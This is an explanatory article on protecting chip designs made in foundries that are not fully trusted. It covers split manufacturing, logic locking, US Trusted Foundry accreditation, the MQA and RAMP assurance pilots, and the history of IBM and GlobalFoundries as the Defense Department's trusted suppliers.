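# Trusted foundries, split manufacturing and logic locking: making chips in factories one does not trust

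## What a foundry sees and what it could do

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a small piece of silicon that carries from a few hundred thousand to many billions of transistors under several layers of metal wiring. Most organisations that design chips do not make them. They send a drawing of the circuit to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other organisations' designs, and usually receive the finished chips about three months later. The foundry needs the drawing to make the chips, so it could also copy the circuit or change it. The customer would find either hard to detect, since nobody can easily inspect billions of buried transistors.

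*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) traces the official concern to 2005, when the US government identified the untrusted foundry as the most significant weakness in the microelectronics supply chain. There are three main responses. The US defence department accredits suppliers, vetting a foundry before trusting it with the design. Split manufacturing divides the work between two factories so that neither receives the whole design. Logic locking adds inputs to the circuit, which computes correctly only when they carry a secret key. How well each response works depends on what a foundry holds and what someone inside it might want to do.

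### From specification to finished chip

The designers of a chip that encrypts a military radio's traffic, for example, start from a written specification of the cipher, speed and power consumption. They turn this into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves between the chip's storage elements at each tick of the clock. Software then translates the code into a netlist, a list of the circuit's logic gates and the connections between them. Each gate is a handful of transistors that computes one simple function, such as AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Trippel and colleagues liken this translation to compiling a program, and it likewise loses much that would help a human reader.

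The netlist has no geometry. Another program lays a grid over the core of the chip, places each gate on one or more squares and draws the wires between the gates. It leaves some squares empty because a full grid would leave too little room for wiring. The result is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, which goes to the foundry as a file, normally in the GDSII format.

The foundry, or a company it licenses, typically supplies the library of ready-drawn gates that designers build the circuit from, so the foundry's engineers can recognise each gate in the drawing. From the gates and wires they can rebuild the netlist, a step that Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, consider trivial for an expert.

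The foundry uses the layout to make a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern of each layer. With these it builds many copies of the chip at once, from the bottom up, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The transistors come first and are called the front end of line (FEOL). The metal wiring above them is the back end of line (BEOL). Its layers are numbered upwards from M1, and short vertical plugs called vias join each layer to the next. In split manufacturing, the FEOL also includes the lowest metal layers, which the first factory makes together with the transistors, and the BEOL means only the upper layers, which a second factory adds.

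Someone then has to test the chips and seal them in packages. The largest foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, sells both services as well as mask making, according to edgar.tools' *TAIWAN SEMICONDUCTOR MANUFACTURING CO LTD*, a summary of one of its filings. A foundry that does the testing also holds the customer's test patterns, the inputs that should expose a faulty chip. *A Novel Tampering Attack on AES Cores with Hardware Trojans* (2020) treats this as common practice. An attacker who knows the tests can design a change that passes them.

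The foundry does not get the specification, the RTL code or the reasons behind them. It has what reverse engineers call a "sea of gates", which takes work to understand. In *SoK*, a review of 187 papers, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) describe how analysts group the gates into modules, match the modules against known circuits and only then try to recover the algorithm.

Still, the foundry starts far ahead of anyone who has only bought the chip. A buyer has to remove the package, usually with acid, then strip the layers one at a time and photograph each under an electron microscope. Software must then stitch the pictures together and pick out the wires and gates. Errors in this process mean that the job takes several copies of the chip. The work is harder with newer chips. Engineers call each generation of manufacturing technology a node and name it by a length, such as 28 nm, where smaller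 is newer. Published work mostly covers nodes from 180 nm to 28 nm, which the industry introduced between 1999 and 2010, and Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers that went to 22 nm or below. The foundry can skip all of this work, but an honest customer who wants to check a modern chip against its layout has to do it.

### Why so few organisations own an advanced factory

Hardly anyone can afford the obvious remedy, which is to own the factory. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* puts the cost of one production module for 2 nm-class chips at roughly $25 billion to $35 billion. Such a module starts about 20,000 wafers a month. A defence order can be as small as five thousand chips, which fill roughly ten wafers if each chip is a centimetre square. An owner making only its own chips would leave the factory idle nearly all the time and would have to spend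 again for the next node.

Foundries solve this by pooling customers. TSMC, which began the dedicated-foundry business in 1987, made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that TSMC took 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung of South Korea at 5.9% and SMIC of China at 5.4%. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), only TSMC, Samsung and the American company Intel compete at the 2 nm node, and all three are foreign to designers in most of the world.

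### The threats

Security engineers usually sort harms by the property each one damages. Confidentiality means the design stays secret. Integrity means the chip does what its designers intended and nothing else. Availability means the customer can get chips when it needs them.

A foundry can breach confidentiality by reverse engineering the circuit, which here means working out from the layout how the circuit works. The foundry or a single employee can also copy a block from the layout and reuse or sell it, perhaps without understanding it. Designers often license blocks from other companies, so one stolen layout can expose the property of several firms.

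Overbuilding, in which the foundry makes more chips than the customer ordered and sells the surplus, fits the scheme less well. The extra chips may match the design exactly, and no secret has to leave the foundry. Overbuilding probably still belongs with confidentiality, because the harm comes from someone using the design without permission, and a layout that is useless without a secret would prevent it.

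A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, made during design or manufacture, that damages the chip's integrity. It typically has a trigger that a rare event activates, and a payload that then leaks information, corrupts the chip's internal state or stops the chip working. A Trojan in the radio chip might leak the encryption key, which would expose the user's secrets without affecting the secrecy of the design.

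The foundry cannot enlarge the chip to fit a Trojan, because the customer would notice, so it must use empty squares of the grid or clear space itself. This is a weak limit. Trippel and colleagues tested existing defences that crowd the layout to leave an attacker less room, using over 60 layouts of three circuits. Some did nothing useful, while others reduced the openings but still left between tens and thousands of ways to insert a given Trojan.

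Perez and Pagliarini went further and had a chip made. Acting first as victim and then as attacker, they designed a 65 nm test chip with four encryption cores and added to each a Trojan that leaks its key. The attack worked on every sample they tested, and they put the time needed to mount it at little more than an hour. They assumed the attacker was one rogue employee with the finished layout and ordinary design software. A small test chip at an old node is an easy target, and the experiment did not include whatever internal controls a commercial foundry runs. Still, it suggests that inserting a Trojan requires neither a conspiracy nor a deep understanding of the victim's design.

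The customer also cannot rule out tampering by cutting open a few chips, because the foundry may have altered only part of the batch. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) considers a foundry that does this by paying for a second set of masks. The extra masks cost money, so this is a worry mainly for chips that guard something valuable, such as those in bank cards or weapons.

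A foundry can damage availability by refusing to supply chips, which requires no access to the design. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the two foundries paused some shipments to Chinese customers in November 2026, when new US export rules took effect. The rules cover the 16 nm and 14 nm nodes, which are about a decade old. The foundries were following a government's orders, so a customer worried about availability has to consider the states that can give a foundry orders as well as the foundry itself.

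The same rules also affect secrecy. A foundry is no longer allowed to judge a chip's performance from the customer's specifications, according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*. This seems to give foundries a reason to look more closely at what they are making, and customers who hide their designs may have more trouble finding a foundry.

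### Two attackers

Suppose one corner of the radio chip has four input signals, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and contains two AND gates and one OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one of its inputs is 1. Suppose also that some defence hides the wires from the foundry, so it sees only the gates.

One attacker does not know the design and wants to learn it. From the gates alone she cannot tell whether the circuit computes

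(*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND *d*)

or

((*a* AND *b*) OR *c*) AND *d*.

These are different circuits. When *a* and *b* are 1 and *c* and *d* are 0, the upper one outputs 1 and the lower one outputs 0. The defence works as long as she cannot deduce the wiring.

Another attacker already has the netlist. He knows that the circuit is the lower one and that *d* means "the operator has entered the right code". He wants to alter the final AND gate so that the output ignores *d*. He only needs to find out which of the two AND gates on the silicon is the final one, and if he guesses, he has an even chance of being right. A defence that keeps attackers from learning the design may therefore do nothing against one who already knows it and wants to change it. To stop him, the designer has to make the target gate look like a great many others.

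Researchers have disagreed about which attacker to plan for. In *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (2013), Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues assume an attacker who has information about the circuit and wants to insert something malicious. *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017) assumes one who has the foundry's technology libraries but does not know what the chip does. In *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020), Perez and Pagliarini give most weight to the attacker without the netlist. They argue that a netlist can only come from a traitor inside the design company, who could as easily have stolen the complete layout, and then hiding part of it from the foundry "virtually stops making sense".

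That is fair if theft is the only source. But chips contain many standard blocks, and the attacker in the same two researchers' silicon experiment needed no stolen netlist. He recognised an encryption core by its regular structure, without understanding the chip as a whole. Many real attackers would presumably also know little about most of the chip but a lot about the part they want to alter.

### Who is trusted, and with what

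An attacker may also have a working chip, which he can feed with inputs to see what comes out. According to Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu in *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property*, research on logic locking assumes that the attacker has one, perhaps bought on the open market, while research on split manufacturing usually assumes that he does not, on the grounds that the users are trustworthy and the chip may never have been made before. Logic locking also relies on a memory in the chip that keeps the key safe from tampering, and in 2019 Knechtel and colleagues described such memories as still under development.

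The table sets these assumptions beside those of accreditation. Its last row concerns availability, which none of the three methods secures by technical means.

| Party | Accreditation | Split manufacturing | Logic locking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design house | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted, with its design software |
| Factory making the transistors | Trusted with the whole layout | Untrusted; sees only the FEOL | Untrusted; sees the whole locked layout but lacks the key |
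| Factory adding the upper metal | Trusted; normally the same factory | Trusted with the hidden wires | Untrusted; normally the same factory |
| Testing and packaging | Trusted, if also accredited | Usually trusted | Untrusted |
| End user | Trusted | Trusted to keep working chips from the attacker | Untrusted |
| Key holder | None | None | Trusted to load the key and keep it secret |
| Who can still stop supply | The foundry | Either factory | The foundry or the key holder |

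## How Trusted Foundry accreditation works and what it proves

Under accreditation, the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, vets the foundry and the other companies that will handle a design, then lets them see all of it. The scheme began in 2004, when the department and the National Security Agency (NSA) set up the Trusted Access Program Office to secure a supply of chips for the military and the intelligence agencies. David Walker, an Air Force official, said at a National Academies workshop in 2016 that the department wanted to stop adversaries from catching up with its technology, and feared that they would exploit weaknesses in its chips or sabotage the weapons that depend on them.

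The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) now runs the programme and accredits suppliers as trusted. The Trusted Access Program Office manages the contracts through which government customers get their chips made.

### Which chips need a trusted supplier

The current version of DoD Instruction 5200.44, the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), requires the use of these suppliers for custom-designed, custom-made chips that go into an important system or have a specific military use. The requirement also covers related services for these chips, such as packaging. Important systems include national security systems, any system in which a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have a high impact, and others that officials judge critical to a military or intelligence mission. The systems listed include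 nuclear weapons, missile defence and protected satellite communications.

The encryption chip in a military radio would need a trusted supplier, but the memory chip beside it probably would not, because the radio's maker can buy it from a catalogue. The same goes for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the buyer sets after it leaves the factory. Programmes must still manage the risk from such parts, for example by studying intelligence on the supplier and testing for counterfeits, but the rule allows them to buy from companies without accreditation.

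When no trusted supplier can make the chip, the head of the military service or defence agency concerned may approve another source after weighing the risks. The original version of the rule, the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks (TSN)* (2012), did not include this option in its main requirement, so a programme that could not comply had to ask for a waiver. A working group of the industry association NDIA warned that waivers could become increasingly frequent.

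### What DMEA inspects

DMEA inspects the supplier rather than the chip. According to the Trusted Access Program Office's *Trusted Supplier Program*, trust comes from assessing "the integrity of the people and processes" that design, make and distribute critical parts. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2024), a set of slides by the programme's outreach contractor, lists the requirements. The supplier needs cleared premises and staff, a quality system, controls on the manufacturing process, a way of tracking every design change, and a chain-of-custody plan with supporting documents. It must also undergo internal and external audits.

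The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency grants the clearances to sites and individuals at DMEA's request. Accreditation requires them, as CALCE's *Reducing Counterfeit Risk Through the Use of DoD Trusted Suppliers* explains, and they allow the supplier to work on classified programmes.

A chain of custody is a continuous record of who held something and when. For the radio chip, it would begin with the layout file and continue through the masks, the wafers and the packaged chips. If every company along the way is accredited, the customer should be able to trace the chip back to the original file. A forger who slips copies into the supply chain has no such record.

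How staff handle the data depends on how sensitive the design is. Coleman (2023) gives examples in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*. For an export-controlled design, the factory would keep the files apart from other customers' data, let only US persons access them and follow a set procedure for scrapping wafers. For a classified design, engineers would work on a classified network, cleared staff would oversee the handling of masks and wafers, and the chips would be packaged in a secure room. The factory does not need a separate production line for this.

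DMEA accredits eight kinds of service:

- design
- aggregation, which combines several customers' designs for one production run
- brokering
- mask making
- foundry work
- post-processing
- packaging and assembly
- testing

A company can hold accreditation for some of these services and not others. The Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), a certificate for a division of the defence contractor BAE Systems, covers design, aggregation, brokering, packaging and testing, but not foundry work. A customer who wants every step to be trusted therefore has to check the accreditation for each one. An old list from the Trusted Foundry Program shows DMEA itself as accredited for five services, including foundry work at its site in California.

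The BAE certificate puts all five services in "Category 1A", a label that companies like to quote in press releases. The label refers to the importance of the systems that the chips go into, not to the quality of the factory or its technology. The certificate defines Category 1A as meeting "Mission Assurance Category 1" in an older defence instruction, 8500.2, but does not explain the letter A. Mission Assurance Category 1 was the Department of Defense's top grade for systems that forces in the field could not do without. The department's *Report on Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014) recounts that the trusted-supplier rule once used the same grade. The 2024 version of the rule sorts systems by impact level instead, so the label seems to be left over from the earlier scheme.

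The certificate ran for two years, and DMEA also has to review each accreditation annually.

*US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms; Taiwan chipmakers seek indirect orders* (Chen and Shen, September 2024) gives the latest published count, 83 accredited suppliers. The count was also 83 a year earlier, when the suppliers offered 193 accredited services, according to Chesebrough. The Trusted Foundry Program listed only 49 suppliers in early 2017. The total may have changed since the September 2024 report. DMEA accredited another plant in Category 1A that October, according to I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024).

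### Sharing a wafer

Commercial foundries have little reason to accept small defence orders one at a time, so a customer may be unable to place an order even at a cleared factory. The Trusted Access Program Office combines the orders of many government customers and negotiates access for all of them together.

The Trusted Access Program Office's *Foundry Flow* describes how a customer submits a design to the trusted plants of GlobalFoundries, the programme's main foundry. The office first gives the customer a process design kit with the factory's drawing rules and its models of how the transistors behave. The customer can also use ready-made circuit blocks that the government has already bought. The customer does all the design work with ordinary commercial software and hands over the finished layout file.

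For a prototype, the design can then go on a multi-project wafer, whose masks carry several customers' designs side by side. Every wafer yields some chips of each design. If ten customers take equal areas, each pays for about a tenth of the masks. A customer that needs more chips can have its own production run.

Customers normally get back bare silicon from a prototype run, and nobody has tested whether it works. A shared run produces loose chips, and a dedicated run produces whole wafers. The office offers only limited testing and packaging, so many customers must arrange these steps elsewhere.

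### What the clearances prove

The Trusted Access Program Office promises that its trusted sources will protect chips from reverse engineering, prevent tampering, keep a chain of custody and ensure that no reasonable threat disrupts supply. Together, these promises cover confidentiality, integrity and availability.

In 2022 the Senate Armed Services Committee told Victoria Coleman, the chief scientist of the Air Force, to review how the department secures its chips. She assembled 27 experts from government, defence contractors, the chip industry and universities. They met in person four times and reported in August 2023 in slides that represent the panel's consensus.

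The panel found that the scheme mainly protects secrecy. It gives the department reason to believe that classified information in a design has not reached unauthorized people. For integrity, the panel said, the Trusted Foundry approach "assumes but does not verify" that good commercial practice is enough. Its members thought it reasonable to assume, but impossible to prove, that cleared staff had not subverted the manufacturing process.

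The panel is right on the main point, though it is probably a little hard on DMEA, whose audits and tracking of design changes must make some kinds of tampering more difficult. Clearances make it less likely that a factory employs a rogue like the one in Perez and Pagliarini's experiment. If it does employ one, DMEA's inspections would not expose the altered chip, because no step compares the silicon with the design.

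The scheme also covers only a small part of what the department buys. The vast majority of chips in US defence equipment are commercial products, and the department uses custom chips as a last resort. Some of the custom chips also come from outside the accredited chain, though the panel gave no percentage.

GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process gained accreditation only on 31 March 2023, and the department then had no plan to accredit anything more advanced. The panel thought it would be a mistake to extend the existing methods to the most advanced factories. Automated equipment does most of the work there, so procedures built around staff with security clearances would cost a lot and add little security.

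### Judging a chip from factory data

The panel examined an alternative called Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance (MQA), a defence effort to judge a chip's integrity from data recorded during its design and manufacture. A modern factory already measures its wafers at many points because small deviations can ruin them. Under MQA, the factory would hand over some of these records so that independent reviewers could search them for signs of interference.

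Suppose the radio chip's wafers normally wait two hours between two steps, and one batch waits nine. The delay may have an innocent cause, but it would also have given someone time to tamper with the batch. Reviewers can also ask whether the factory treated this customer's wafers differently from the rest, or whether it started more wafers than the customer ordered, which would point to overbuilding. In the design, they look at how the licensed circuit blocks were checked and whether the layout leaves room for a Trojan.

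The panel said that accreditation depends on trusting people, while MQA depends on trusting data. This is slightly misleading, because the data come from the factory. A rogue employee may find it hard to alter both the layout and every record that would reveal the change, but a foundry whose management was complicit could send the reviewers false records. MQA therefore seems most useful against an attacker inside an honest company, and it works only if that company agrees to share its records.

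| | Accreditation | MQA |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for trust | Cleared people and controlled procedures | Records from design and manufacture |
| Main property protected | Confidentiality | Integrity |
| Factories it suits | Older ones, with more manual work | Modern, automated ones |
| State in August 2023 | In use since 2004 | Prototype |
| Main gap | No check that the factory made the chip faithfully | No means of limiting access by nationality or clearance |

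### The GPS receiver

MQA grew out of a problem with a military GPS receiver. Ordinary GPS signals are easy to jam and imitate, so the US military uses a stronger, encrypted signal called M-code. The department wanted a small, low-power M-code receiver, which required a custom chip more advanced than any accredited supplier could then make. Studies by the programme and its contractors found no way round this.

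The programme asked for relief from Instruction 5200.44, and the department's acquisition office refused. The programme's engineers then wrote an analysis to show that other precautions could adequately protect a chip made in a commercial foundry. The acquisition chief approved it and called it a pilot for the rest of the department. More than 80% of the programme's approach later overlapped with the draft MQA guidance for custom chips at the lowest level of assurance.

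Export law was a second obstacle. The US arms-export rules, known as ITAR, keep technical data about weapons away from foreign nationals, and a commercial foundry employs many foreign nationals. The programme therefore left the specifically military features out of the chip during manufacture and loaded them afterwards. The State Department agreed that such a chip was not an arms export when it left the factory. Solving both problems took more than two years.

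This case does not yet show that commercial foundries can meet defence requirements, although the panel concluded that it did. When the panel reported, engineers were still designing and verifying the chip, so no factory had made it and nobody had tried the checks on its silicon. The design files that reached government reviewers also lacked some important blocks, because the companies that owned them had not agreed to share them, so the reviewers could not fully rebuild the design and confirm that it was sound. The programme had obtained permission to use a commercial foundry and found a sensible way to keep its secrets out of the factory altogether.

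### The RAMP pilot

The larger trial was Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP), a defence programme that Microsoft led. Its purposes were to try out a commercial cloud service for designing defence chips and to test a draft of the MQA standard on real designs. (RAMP-C is a different programme.)

Contractors supplied three of them. BAE Systems contributed a microprocessor for spacecraft and a chip that mixes analogue and digital circuits. Raytheon contributed a digital transceiver built as a chiplet, a small chip meant to share a package with others. Intel made two of the designs on its Intel 16 process, and GlobalFoundries made the third on its 12 nm process. Design work started in November 2021, the finished layouts went to the factories in December 2022, and the wafers were complete by May 2023.

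The pilot tested only the first of the three levels of assurance defined in NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022). The level depends on how much the country would suffer if the system failed or an enemy subverted it, and on how important the chip is to that system. The pilot also ended at the finished wafer, so it didn't cover packaging, which the panel considered one of the riskiest stages.

Both design teams and both factories delivered what the government asked for. Except for the country of origin, all the requested data already existed as part of normal work, but the companies had never compiled it or put it in a form that outsiders could use. Much of the extra effort came from doing this for the first time, and the panel expected that effort to shrink with repetition and automation.

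The review of the design data found previously undetected inconsistencies, gaps and vulnerabilities. These findings are the best evidence for MQA, since accreditation would not have looked for such problems. The panel did not describe the vulnerabilities, so it is unclear whether they were serious or exploitable. The review of the manufacturing data was still under way when the panel reported, so the pilot had not yet shown that factory records can reveal tampering, which is the result MQA most needs. The slides also do not mention anyone deliberately altering a batch to see whether the reviewers would notice.

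Companies were reluctant to let others see their data. Licences for some circuit blocks restricted access to named individuals. Some makers of design software demanded a confidentiality agreement before a reviewer could look at their programs' output, which is needed for any check. Three designs could be handled through special arrangements, but the panel doubted that these would work for many more.

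Reviewers also had too much to read. Each company used its own format, and staff compiled the reports by hand. The clearest warning signs may appear only when someone compares two sets of records, such as the checks on a licensed block and the position of that block on the chip, which is very hard to do by hand across a whole design. If a reviewer found something suspicious months later, the programme also had to decide whether to delay the chip or accept the risk, with no guidance on how much risk was tolerable.

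### A number nobody can supply

The panel disliked the name of the method it was reviewing because, in its view, assurance "cannot be measured or quantified", although people can evaluate it from evidence. For example, the RAMP pilot treated all threats as equally likely and equally harmful because nobody had figures for likelihood or harm. Factory data can show that a batch waited nine hours, but turning that into a probability of sabotage would require estimates of how often adversaries try and how often they succeed without leaving a trace.

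The department had earlier told its inspector general that it could not plan a move to MQA until someone had proved the method at least as protective as the Trusted Foundry model. The Senate committee feared that this set an impossible standard. The panel's reasoning suggests the committee was right, because the proof would require a measure of how much protection accreditation gives, and no such measure exists.

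The panel therefore rejected the choice between the two and proposed that factories offer "overlays", sets of extra steps added to their normal commercial process. One would supply MQA checks for integrity, another would keep export-controlled designs away from foreigners, and a third would protect classified designs as the Trusted Foundry does now. Each programme would pick the overlays it needed. The radio chip, if its design were classified, would get the MQA checks and the classified handling, while an office laptop would get neither.

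The scheme is reasonable, but cost estimates for the classified overlay ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel found none of them credible without further analysis.

### Is the factory really the safest place?

The panel claimed that the department had been guarding the wrong part of the process. It divided a chip's life into ten stages and rated the risk at each. Tampering would have serious consequences at any stage, but the panel thought it likely during design, packaging, testing and configuration, and unlikely during mask and wafer fabrication. It also rated the risk to confidentiality in the factory as low, and advised the department to spend new money elsewhere.

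An intelligence service that wanted to corrupt a chip would probably look for an easier method than attacking the foundry. Hundreds of engineers and many outside companies may handle a design before it reaches the foundry, and changing a line of code is much easier than changing a transistor. A leading foundry also watches its process closely and guards its customers' designs because its business depends on it.

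The panel asked how an adversary could alter a chip without the factory noticing, but much of the academic work is about what happens if the factory, or the state that controls it, is the adversary. Someone who buys from a well-run foundry in a friendly country can accept the panel's ranking and still regard a foundry in a hostile country as the greatest danger. The ranking does not help a customer decide which kind of foundry it is dealing with.

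Perez and Pagliarini's experiment is harder to reconcile with the panel's view, since they assumed only a single bad employee, who changes the layout before anyone makes the masks. An otherwise honest factory would then manufacture the altered chip perfectly. No batch would wait too long and every wafer would match its neighbours, so the process data would probably look normal. To catch him, someone would have to compare the layout used for the masks with the file the customer sent, or examine the chip itself. Leading foundries may well have internal controls that would stop him, but the panel's public slides cite no test of them. Three of the briefings the panel received were classified, including one from NSA on threats, and outsiders cannot tell how much the ranking depends on them.

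The ranking also reflects the protections already in place. The panel said the department had historically concentrated on masks and wafers and done little about the weaker stages. A low rating after years of protecting masks and wafers is not evidence that the risk would stay low without that protection. The ratings also cover digital chips made in modern factories, at about 12 nm and newer. Many accredited suppliers use much older technology, and the panel described older plants as dependent on people.

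Rating each stage separately can also miss an attack that spans two of them. For example, a dishonest tester could pass chips that contain a Trojan inserted by the foundry. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of cooperation between attackers.

Some of the panel's members had a commercial interest in its conclusions. One worked for Intel, which sells foundry services, and another had been Intel's chief technology officer. Microsoft, which led RAMP, also had an employee on the panel. But the panel also included NSA's head of hardware reverse engineering and a manager from Sandia, a national laboratory that works on nuclear weapons, and both endorsed the same conclusions. The ranking is probably sound advice on where the customer of a reputable, advanced factory should spend its next dollar, but it is a much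 weaker reason to stop checking the chips the factory makes.

### What became of MQA

The department kept the idea of MQA but dropped the name. Rink (2023) had described plans for a new instruction that would allow trusted suppliers where available and other methods where necessary. The February 2024 version of Instruction 5200.44 still put accredited suppliers first. In June 2025, the Department of Defense issued Instruction 5200.50, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), which uses the term "evidence-based assurance". It does not mention MQA or use the word "quantifiable", to which the panel had objected.

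Under the new instruction, a programme can meet its needs through accredited suppliers, evidence-based assurance or another risk-based method approved by the head of its service or agency. It must still buy custom chips from an accredited supplier when one is available. The evidence to consider includes test results, the chip's security features, the handling of licensed blocks and the use of an accredited supplier. The list is open-ended but does not mention factory process records, the most distinctive part of MQA.

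The technical guidance has come slowly. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists best practices for FPGAs at all three levels of assurance, which the agency had published by June 2023. The agency did not publish its first two reports on custom chips, or application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), until 25 August 2026. One catalogues threats in 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, and the other gives best practices for level 1.

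The level 1 report keeps the existing order of preference, according to the chip-security company Rambus. Programmes must use accredited suppliers unless they ask for a waiver, and they should carry out additional checks on any work done outside the trusted chain. The report covers a chip's development from requirements to delivery, which is about the breadth the panel wanted. It mainly covers single chips in their own packages, so designs such as Raytheon's chiplet fall largely outside it. It generally leaves secrecy to other rules.

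Level 1 is for systems whose failure would reduce a government capability but leave essential capabilities working. NSA has not yet published the reports on custom chips for levels 2 and 3, which will cover the systems that matter most.

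## Who makes the trusted chips: from IBM to Intel

DMEA can accredit a factory only if its owner wants the work, and few owners of advanced factories do. For most of the programme's life, the Department of Defense has had a single accredited source for its most advanced custom chips. IBM was that source until 2015, when GlobalFoundries took over. The department has also helped pay for Intel to become a foundry that can make still more advanced chips. All three companies earned most of their money elsewhere, and the government's orders were never large enough to determine what they did with their factories.

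### The contract with IBM

The NSA signed up IBM in 2004 because no other American company could make the advanced chips that the military and intelligence agencies needed, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. IBM had already been the trusted foundry for eleven years when it sold its factories, although the 2023 expert review traces the programme to that sale.

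In February 2005 the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Defense Department, warned that chip technology was moving abroad at an alarming pace and that the department had "no overall vision" of the chips it would need. In 2006 the department opened the programme to companies with older technology. By August 2014 it had accredited 63 suppliers besides IBM, 15 of which could make chips. Industry officials told GAO that customers had made little use of these suppliers, mainly because they could not match IBM's technology.

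The contract gave the government little hold over IBM. *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018), by the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, describes two ten-year contracts. The second began in 2014 and consisted of one-year options that either side could decline. Members of Congress learned of this arrangement at an October 2015 hearing, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics* (2015). Kristen Baldwin, a senior engineering official at the Defense Department, explained that IBM would agree to nothing longer and that nobody else had bid, and Representative Jackie Speier sarcastically called the arrangement "really smart."

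By then IBM had left. It expected to lose about $750 million a year by keeping its chip factories, according to Andre Gudger, the department's head of industrial policy. The government was paying contractors about $65 million a year for trusted services. Even if IBM had kept all of that as profit, the money would have covered less than a tenth of the loss.

IBM paid GlobalFoundries about $1.5 billion to take the factories. It announced the transfer in October 2014 and completed it in July 2015. Gudger told the hearing that the government had no legal power to keep a company in a business that was losing money.

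### A foreign owner

GlobalFoundries had its headquarters in the United States but belonged to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi government investment fund. Foreign ownership was awkward for a scheme that bases trust on cleared people in cleared premises. The two plants, in New York and Vermont, therefore went into a separate American subsidiary under a Special Security Agreement. Such agreements let a foreign-owned company do classified work by restricting what the owner can see and control.

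The Defense Security Service, which then handled clearances, added rules on visits, exports and joint business projects. Most of the staff and procedures stayed the same, and an IBM unit outside the sale continued to oversee security. DMEA gave the plants an interim accreditation, and the government transferred IBM's contract to the new subsidiary.

Production continued, but officials disagreed about how long it would last. Gudger told the hearing that access was safe for the next few years, and Mak replied that GAO was not convinced it was safe even for the next year. The department's later written answers partly supported Mak. The existing contract assured access until June 2017 but required the plants to remain trusted suppliers only until the end of March 2016.

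In November 2015 the department asked its buyers to set aside money for "lifetime buys", in which a customer orders all the chips it will ever need at once. This works for a finished design whose factory may close, but it is a poor general remedy because the department buys thousands of kinds of components, and many would be obsolete before anyone used them.

A survey found that 139 programmes, 120 of which needed trusted services, were using the former IBM plants. Gudger said at the hearing that losing the plants would cost more than a billion dollars, but in written answers he and Baldwin put the cost in the hundreds of millions. Neither estimate came with a calculation, so they show only that the loss would be expensive.

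### A very small customer

Gudger put the department's share of the chip market at less than 1%. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies estimated in 2018 that the Trusted Foundry contract brought in less than 2% of GlobalFoundries' revenue. It added that the company had not made a profit since it was founded in 2009, so it had a strong reason to drop unprofitable work.

Small orders also make each chip expensive. According to Baldwin, a 3-by-4-millimetre chip could cost less than $290 if a customer paid for a whole prototype run, or more than $3,300 on a shared wafer at an advanced node. The shared run costs less in total but yields few chips. She said a commercial customer ordering similar quantities from the same foundry would pay about the same, which suggests that volume affects the price much more than security does.

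Designing chips is also expensive. Brett Hamilton, a Navy engineer in charge of trusted microelectronics, cited an estimate of more than $300 million to design one custom chip at the 10 nm node, which few defence programmes could afford. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) says that raising an order from 10,000 chips to 100,000 would still leave it too small to justify a modern design, and that the department would struggle to produce competitive designs at the newest nodes even if a factory made the chips for free.

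A customer in this position cannot persuade a foundry to spend billions on its next process. In August 2018 GlobalFoundries, the department's most advanced trusted supplier, abandoned its 7 nm process and stopped trying to keep up with TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

Two months later the Potomac Institute warned that the department was at very high risk of soon losing GlobalFoundries altogether, and it advised the government to prepare by adopting split manufacturing. But GlobalFoundries has stayed in the programme, and in September 2023 it won the third ten-year contract, the first of which was IBM's.

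The new contract lets the government spend up to $3.1 billion over ten years, and the first award was for $17.3 million, as GlobalFoundries (2023) announced. Spending the full amount would mean an average of $310 million a year, nearly five times the 2015 figure for all trusted services, but the government has not promised to do so.

### How far behind the trusted factories fell

The table compares the programme's best node with the newest one in commercial production. Node names are labels for generations rather than measurements, and companies use them differently, so the comparison is rough.

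| Date | Most advanced accredited node | Newest node in commercial production |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | IBM's, at or near the leading edge | 90 nm |
| 2015 | Below 90 nm, at the former IBM plants | 14 nm |
| 2018 | Sources conflict: 90 nm or smaller | 7 nm |
| 2023 | 12 nm | 3 nm |
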